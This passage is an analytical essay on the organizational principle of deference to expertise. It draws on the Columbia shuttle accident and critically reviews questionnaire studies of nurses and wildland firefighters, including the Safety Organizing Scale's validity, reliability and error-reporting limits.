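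The Columbia accident fits the idea of deferring to expertise rather than to experts surprisingly well. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found, in a finding also reproduced by Spaceflight Now, that the information available during the flight was enough to determine the foam's effect on both the tiles and the reinforced carbon-carbon (RCC). No one person had the answer, but people could have put it together. In practice, deferring to expertise would have meant giving the analysts the pictures they wanted, without anyone having to accept their conclusions. The pictures might not have saved the crew, but they would have let people examine the wing instead of debating who the expert was.

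### Recognition, disagreement and responsibility

One objection is that people must recognize an expert before they can defer to one. Someone who needs advice about RCC probably doesn't know enough to judge who the experts are, and so must rely on rank, experience and reputation, the signs the principle warns against. Prejudice can also hinder deference. *Revisiting high-reliability organizing* (Ford, 2018) lists differences between generations among the obstacles.

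The best reply is that checking where someone's expertise ends takes less knowledge than checking whether they are right. Ham didn't need to understand carbon panels to ask Schomburg whether he had worked on them, or how many strikes of this size he had seen. Such questions would have revealed much about the limits of his expertise, but they would not have revealed Gordon's mistake, because he was speaking within his own field. The reply therefore covers experts who stray outside their field but not those who are wrong within it, and I doubt that any rule about whom to trust could cover those.

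Experts also disagree. The fire crew that Minei and Bisel studied argued for weeks over a hose setting, while firefighters from outside the team said that either setting could have worked. Deferring to the expert is no use when two experts disagree. It helps a little that the principle assigns authority over a problem and doesn't require believing everything the expert says. Disagreement between knowledgeable people is also a sign that the question is still open, and sometimes a simple test can settle it, as a photograph might have done for Columbia. The principle doesn't specify who must choose when there is no test and no time.

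A third worry is that it becomes unclear who is responsible when authority moves from one person to another. On Columbia, the head of safety deferred to the managers, the managers relied on Schomburg, and Schomburg was giving an opinion on a decision that wasn't his, so each of them could say that somebody else was responsible. A defender of the principle can answer that a superior who hands over a decision is still responsible for choosing the right person, giving that person what they need and taking the decision back if things change.

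That answer seems right to me, but it requires someone to announce that the decision has moved. NASA's procedures called for a Tiger Team, a group with defined roles and a checklist, to handle a strike like this one. Nobody gave the engineers that status, so no manager in the shuttle program led them or was responsible for their work. CAIB describes them as being in "a kind of organizational limbo", with no guidance except the date managers expected their results.

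## Measuring deference to expertise in hospitals and fire crews

Measuring deference in ordinary organizations, before anyone knows what will go wrong, would avoid the hindsight in Weick and Sutcliffe's main cases. Researchers have mostly tried to do this by giving questionnaires to hospital staff and people in the US wildland fire agencies. Most questions are about whether colleagues share what they know, and very few are about who gets to decide.

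### The book's own audits

The 2007 edition of *Managing the Unexpected* has a chapter of audits. Black and McBride (2013), in *Assessing High Reliability Practices in Wildland Fire Management*, describe them as short questionnaires on each of the five principles. Because deference to expertise has its own audit, a group can find that it discusses its failures well but tends to leave decisions with the wrong people.

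The same chapter has a simplified version, the Mindfulness Organizing Scale, which covers all five principles together. The book supports the scale's validity with hospital research by Timothy Vogus, an American management scholar. *Validation of the Italian version of the Mindfulness Organizing Scale* (Magnano and Ramaci, 2017) tested the nine-item scale alongside separate scales for single principles, including deference. Deference can therefore be scored separately, though few of the hospital and fire studies report a separate score.

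The audits are meant for organizations examining themselves. They may work well for starting debate, but their usefulness as measurements depends heavily on who fills them in. A manager who completes the deference audit alone is probably the person least able to tell whether subordinates hold back.

### Nine statements for nurses

Most of the hospital research uses the scale that Vogus and Sutcliffe developed in *The Safety Organizing Scale* (2007). They drew its items from the HRO literature and their own fieldwork in two nursing units and two emergency departments. Seven experts reviewed the items, and 45 nurses on a coronary care unit tried them out. Vogus and Sutcliffe then surveyed the registered nurses of 13 Catholic hospitals in one American health system, and 1,685 of the 3,298 nurses replied, from 125 units. The nurses rated how well each statement described their unit, from 1 (not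 at all) to 7 (to a very great extent).

| Principle | What nurses rated | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Preoccupation with failure | Telling the next nurse what to look out for | 5.55 |
| | Identifying activities they don't want to go wrong | 4.87 |
| Reluctance to simplify | Discussing other ways to do normal work | 4.29 |
| Sensitivity to operations | Having a good "map" of each other's talents | 5.05 |
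| | Discussing skills, so that they know who has specialized knowledge | 4.76 |
| Commitment to resilience | Talking about mistakes and how to learn from them | 4.95 |
| | Discussing how they could have prevented an error | 5.16 |
| Deference to expertise | Using colleagues' unique skills to resolve a problem | 5.46 |
| | Rapidly pooling expertise in a patient crisis | 5.86 |

The paper defines deference in the usual way, but neither of its two deference statements mentions authority or rank. Suppose a new nurse thinks that a patient's breathing is getting worse, and the charge nurse disagrees. The charge nurse calls three colleagues over, hears everyone out, and then does what the charge nurse had already planned. Because the nurses pooled their expertise, all of them could honestly give the unit a 7, even though the charge nurse kept the authority to decide.

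The instructions narrow the scale further by having nurses rate how they and "the other RNs" (registered nurses) behave, which leaves out the difference in rank between nurses and doctors. A unit where doctors routinely dismiss nurses' warnings can still score well if the nurses help one another. Vogus and Sutcliffe acknowledge that other researchers need to test the scale with doctors and other staff.

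The statements capture part of the principle, since pooling what several people know fits the 2007 edition's relational view of expertise. The two statements under sensitivity to operations also matter, because people need to know who has which skills before they can defer to anyone. The scale is best understood as a measure of the conditions for deference. It doesn't measure whether a junior person's knowledge ever overrides a senior person's rank.

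### Why one score can't isolate the principle

Vogus and Sutcliffe used confirmatory factor analysis, which tests whether a proposed set of underlying traits can reproduce the correlations among people's answers. A single trait fitted well, with a comparative fit index of 0.964, where 0.95 counts as good. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently the answers rise and fall together, was 0.88 out of a possible 1. Vogus and Sutcliffe therefore averaged the nine ratings into one score.

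The two deference statements make up two ninths of that score. If a unit's ratings on both rise by one point, its score rises by about 0.22. The score would rise just as much if the unit's ratings for talking about mistakes improved by the same total instead. So when higher scores go with fewer errors, the score alone is not enough to tell whether deference contributed.

This doesn't mean that deference is the same as the other four principles. Vogus and Sutcliffe tested their one-trait scale against models that merged it with commitment to the unit or with trust in the manager, and showed that it differed from both. They did not report a comparison with a model of five separate traits. Such a model would have been hard to estimate well because only one statement measures one of the principles.

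The principles may still be partly distinct. The model lets the leftover variation in the two deference statements correlate, which suggests that they share something the general trait doesn't explain. That could be deference, but it could also be similar wording, since both statements are about trying to resolve something.

Theorists still treat the five processes as distinct. Petitta and Martínez-Córcoles (2022), in *A conceptual model of mindful organizing for effective safety and crisis management*, call them "five different and separate processes" that work together. Their review also lists decentralized decision making among the things that may lead to mindful organizing. That would make where authority sits a cause of what the scale measures rather than part of it, which is odd because deference to expertise is a principle about authority.

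### Agreement among nurses

A unit's average score means little if its nurses rate it very differently. Vogus and Sutcliffe checked this with a statistic that shows how interchangeable the ratings within a unit are, and every unit passed easily. But most of the total variation in scores was between nurses in the same unit, and about 20 percent was between units.

They put the reliability of a unit's average at 0.74, just above the usual threshold of 0.70. The formula is

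(MS<sub>B</sub> − MS<sub>W</sub>) / MS<sub>B</sub>,

where MS<sub>B</sub> is the mean square (a measure of variation) between units and MS<sub>W</sub> is the mean square within them. The paper also gives the ratio of the two, MS<sub>B</sub>/MS<sub>W</sub>, as 2.73. Putting that into the formula gives 0.63, which is below the threshold, so one of the published figures is probably a misprint or comes from a different calculation.

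Agreement among nurses is weak evidence of deference. Nurses can share a flattering view of how they handle a crisis, and those who feel ignored may be the least likely to return a questionnaire. Vogus and Sutcliffe found no significant differences in age, education or length of service between the nurses who replied and those who did not, but these comparisons can't show whether the two groups differed in how far they felt heard.

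### Scores and reported errors

Vogus and Sutcliffe compared the scores of 94 units with the medication errors and patient falls each unit reported over the next six months. With staffing, type of unit and several other factors held constant, a unit scoring one point higher reported roughly half as many medication errors and a little over half as many falls.

A one-point difference between units is very large, though. Vogus and Sutcliffe (2007), in *The Impact of Safety Organizing, Trusted Leadership, and Care Pathways*, studied 78 units from the same health system over the same months, and the standard deviation of the units' scores was only 0.35. If the larger study's estimate is right, a 0.35-point difference goes with about 21 percent fewer reported errors, which would still be a worthwhile reduction.

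The main difficulty is that these figures count only reported errors. Earlier research cited in the second paper found that reporting systems caught only 5 to 15 percent of medication errors. If nurses on one unit report a fifth of their errors and nurses on another report a tenth, the first unit will look twice as dangerous even if both make the same number of errors. In the larger study, units where nurses trusted their manager more also reported more medication errors, other things equal, as we would expect if trust makes people more willing to report.

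Vogus and Sutcliffe reply that nurse managers gave lower safety ratings to units with many reported errors, so the reports must partly reflect real danger. This supports their case, but managers presumably see the error reports, and their ratings may simply repeat them. The errors were reported after the survey, which makes the evidence stronger than if both had been measured at the same time. But the analysis doesn't adjust for errors reported *before* the survey, and nurses on a unit that had been doing well might rate their teamwork highly for that reason.

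One result in the second paper fits poorly with the 1999 idea of underspecified structures. High scores were associated with a larger reduction in reported errors on units that made extensive use of care pathways, which are standard protocols for treating a given condition. High-scoring units with extensive pathways reported about three fewer errors than high-scoring units with fewer pathways, compared with an average of 12. Vogus and Sutcliffe argue that clear responsibilities help nurses notice and correct errors. Specifying routine work may leave people more attention for non-routine work. Trust in the manager had a similar but smaller effect, and high scores had less benefit where trust was low.

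### Later hospital studies

The scale has worked fairly well in translation. Ausserhofer, Schubert and colleagues, in *Validity and reliability on three European language versions*, gave German, French and Italian versions to nurses in 35 Swiss hospitals in 2009 and 2010, and 1,633 replied. Their answers were again consistent with the scale measuring a single trait. Nurses who gave higher scores were slightly less likely to report frequent medication errors (the odds ratios ran from 0.88 to 0.96), but scores were not significantly linked to falls. The same nurses gave the scores and reported the errors from memory, so a generally favourable view of their unit could alone produce the correlation.

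In the Swiss data, both deference statements also had minor ceiling effects, which by the study's definition means that more than half of the nurses chose one of the top two answers. If most people say that their unit pools its expertise to a great extent, the statement can't do much to separate good units from ordinary ones. The units may really have been that good, but few nurses seem likely to admit that they don't pool their expertise when a patient is in danger.

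Zaheer, Ginsburg and colleagues (2019), in *Turnover intention of hospital staff in Ontario, Canada*, surveyed 183 nurses, allied health professionals and clerks on four units of one hospital. The average mindful organizing score was 4.34, compared with about 5.1 in the American and Swiss surveys. This is weak evidence that people see less sharing of expertise when they work across professional lines, because four fifths of the respondents were still nurses and the survey covered only one hospital. Scores also correlated fairly strongly (0.52) with a separate measure of teamwork. Once the researchers took teamwork into account, mindful organizing had no direct association with whether staff intended to leave. The scale may partly measure ordinary good teamwork.

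Johnson, Owen and Hessels (2025), in *Influence of Psychological Safety and Safety Climate Perceptions on Nurses’ Infection Prevention*, do report a separate score for deference. In early 2022 they surveyed 259 nurses on medical and surgical units in two hospitals in the north-eastern United States, using the same nine items on a five-point scale. Deference scored highest of the five principles, at 4.2, and reluctance to simplify scored lowest, at 3.6. The same nurses rated psychological safety, the belief that colleagues won't punish you for speaking up or admitting a mistake, at only 3.5.

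Given the wording, the high deference score probably reflects nurses using one another's skills and helping one another in a crisis, which they can do even if junior staff never contradict senior staff. If the score meant that authority moved to whoever knew most about a problem, it would be hard to explain in a place where people feel only moderately safe to say what they know.

Johnson and colleagues correlated the overall score, not the deference score, with how well nurses said they followed infection precautions, so the study doesn't show the effect of deference either. The overall score was related to eight of twelve practices, with correlations of at most 0.30.

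### Surveys of wildland fire staff

Fire agencies seem better places to study the principle because they have explicit ranks and their people face fast-moving events. They also bring strangers together. Black and McBride note that large fires draw in people from elsewhere for assignments of up to 14 days, so the people on a fire keep changing. A nurse who has worked on a ward for six years can know what colleagues are good at, but someone who arrived on a fire yesterday has to rely on titles and reputation.

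The US Forest Service project began with interviews, reported in *Assessing High Reliability Practices in the Wildland Fire Community* (Black, Sutcliffe and colleagues, 2008). Nineteen people, from crew members to senior decision makers, each described one event that had gone well and one that hadn't. The researchers then looked for signs of each principle in these accounts. Their only example of deference is a remark about relying on "those folks with that local knowledge wherever you go". They list this under flexible decision authority, but the speaker was describing where information comes from, and a commander can rely on local people for information while still making every decision.

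*From Theory to Practicality* (Black and Jahn, 2013) describes a later telephone survey of permanent fire managers, from agency administrators to dispatchers and people on the ground. The sampling was better than in the hospital studies, which mostly used hospitals that were convenient or willing. *Variations in high reliability practices in the federal fire community* (McBride and Black, 2012) reports that the researchers picked organizational units at random and then picked smaller units within them. But the survey left out temporary staff, like the dispatcher at Cerro Grande, who may have the most to say about whether anybody listens to them.

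Black and McBride drew on the book's audits and the nurses' scale, and asked whether one score or five better described fire staff's practices. They noted that measuring the principles separately had proved useful in a study of software firms, although that study left out deference.

*Safety climate in the US federal wildland fire management community* (Black and McBride, 2013) found that middle-level supervisors rated high reliability practices significantly lower than people above and below them did. This matters for deference because a warning from a crew usually has to pass through a middle-level supervisor to reach a commander. If the supervisors are right, commanders may believe that information reaches them freely when it doesn't. But in this study, high reliability practices meant the amount of communication within and between units, so once again the result doesn't show who made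 the decisions.

Jahn and Black (2017), in *A model of communicative and hierarchical foundations of high reliability organizing*, examined rank more directly. They observe that the five principles assume something like a flat hierarchy, whereas many exemplary HROs have a steep one. They used data from 574 wildland firefighters in three federal agencies to test a model of how communication helps people work within a hierarchy. Their results suggest that it helps when leaders at every level keep one another aware of the operation and when supervisors and crews treat each other with respect. The method, structural equation modelling, checks whether the correlations in a survey fit a proposed set of causes, but other sets of causes might fit as well. For example, crews may find it easier to be respectful because they perform reliably, rather than perform reliably because they are respectful.

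### When deference keeps people quiet

People may stop speaking up because someone more expert is present, a danger that the book raises only briefly. The interviews show this more clearly than the surveys do. One of the 19 interviewees recalled a bad decision that nobody had challenged. This person had felt uneasy, but knew the vegetation, the area and the terrain less well from experience than any of the other permanent staff, and concluded, "it doesn't look great, but what do I know?" Black and colleagues heard several accounts of people keeping an observation to themselves because they weren't comfortable speaking.

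This interviewee was arguably following the fifth principle by deferring to others who seemed to know more. The mistake was to think that deferring on the decision meant withholding the observation. An experienced colleague could have dismissed the worry in ten seconds or realized that it was right. This is one recollection, and the interviewers had asked for an event that went badly, so it shows that this can happen but not how often.

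In *Overcoming dysfunctional momentum* (2009), Barton and Sutcliffe reached a compatible conclusion from interviews with 28 people in wildland firefighting. The two studies come from the same project, so they aren't fully independent. Barton and Sutcliffe studied why crews carry on with a plan that has stopped working. Noticing early warning signs was necessary but not enough. People changed course after somebody voiced a concern or actively sought another view, because this made the group re-evaluate its plan. Institutional pressures and self-interest affected whether they then acted.

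Seeking other views seems the more useful remedy for the silent interviewee, since it doesn't depend on the least confident person being brave. It also gives the expert a way to help, because a respected burn boss who asks the newest crew member what looks wrong is less likely to silence people than one who waits for objections.

In *Learning When to Stop Momentum*, a later article on the research in MIT Sloan Management Review, Barton and Sutcliffe list five possible causes of this momentum. One is deference to authority, even when leaders aren't especially well informed. This is a problem with rank that the fifth principle is supposed to correct. The evidence that deference to authority keeps bad plans going is therefore somewhat better than the evidence that deference to respected experts does.

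In the reverse problem, everybody claims to be the expert. Minei and Bisel studied a firefighting team through more than 500 hours of observation and 11 interviews. Members based their claims to expertise on either personal experience or technical knowledge and discredited the other kind. This undermined the learning that the discussion was meant to produce. A questionnaire might have missed the problem, because the members were discussing a decision and how to improve it.

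### Watching authority move

The closest thing to direct evidence from hospitals comes from trauma teams. Vogus, Sutcliffe and Weick's *Doing No Harm* describes a 2006 study by Katherine Klein and colleagues, who found that the best leaders practised "dynamic delegation". They handed leadership of the team to junior members, depending on the severity of the case and the junior members' expertise.

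This delegation isn't quite deference to expertise, because it was partly meant to teach junior members to lead, and a leader who delegates for that reason may be giving authority to someone who knows less. Another study that Vogus and colleagues cite found that empowering leadership helped teams learn without compromising safety when the trauma was of low to moderate severity. That is a sensible way to teach, but we can learn little from it about severe cases, which the fifth principle is also meant to cover.

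Lichtner and Westbrook, in *Collective Mindfulness*, think that close observation over time is the most suitable way to study these processes. They accept that questionnaires can help to predict outcomes, but say that scores don't show how people in a particular organization interact. They also knew of no study that had deliberately introduced mindful organizing and then tested its effects. Without such a study, it is hard to rule out that good units simply have better staff, who make fewer errors and also answer questionnaires more positively.

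A researcher who wanted to measure deference to expertise could record, for a series of ordinary problems, who was initially responsible for the decision, who knew most about the problem, and who finally decided. Judging who knew most would be difficult, and would have to be done before the researcher learned the outcome. Some of the data may be easier to get. Vogus and colleagues describe an alert system at Virginia Mason Medical Center that lets any employee immediately halt a process likely to cause harm, much as any sailor can halt flight operations on an aircraft carrier. A hospital with such a system could count how often junior staff use it and how often someone senior overrules them.
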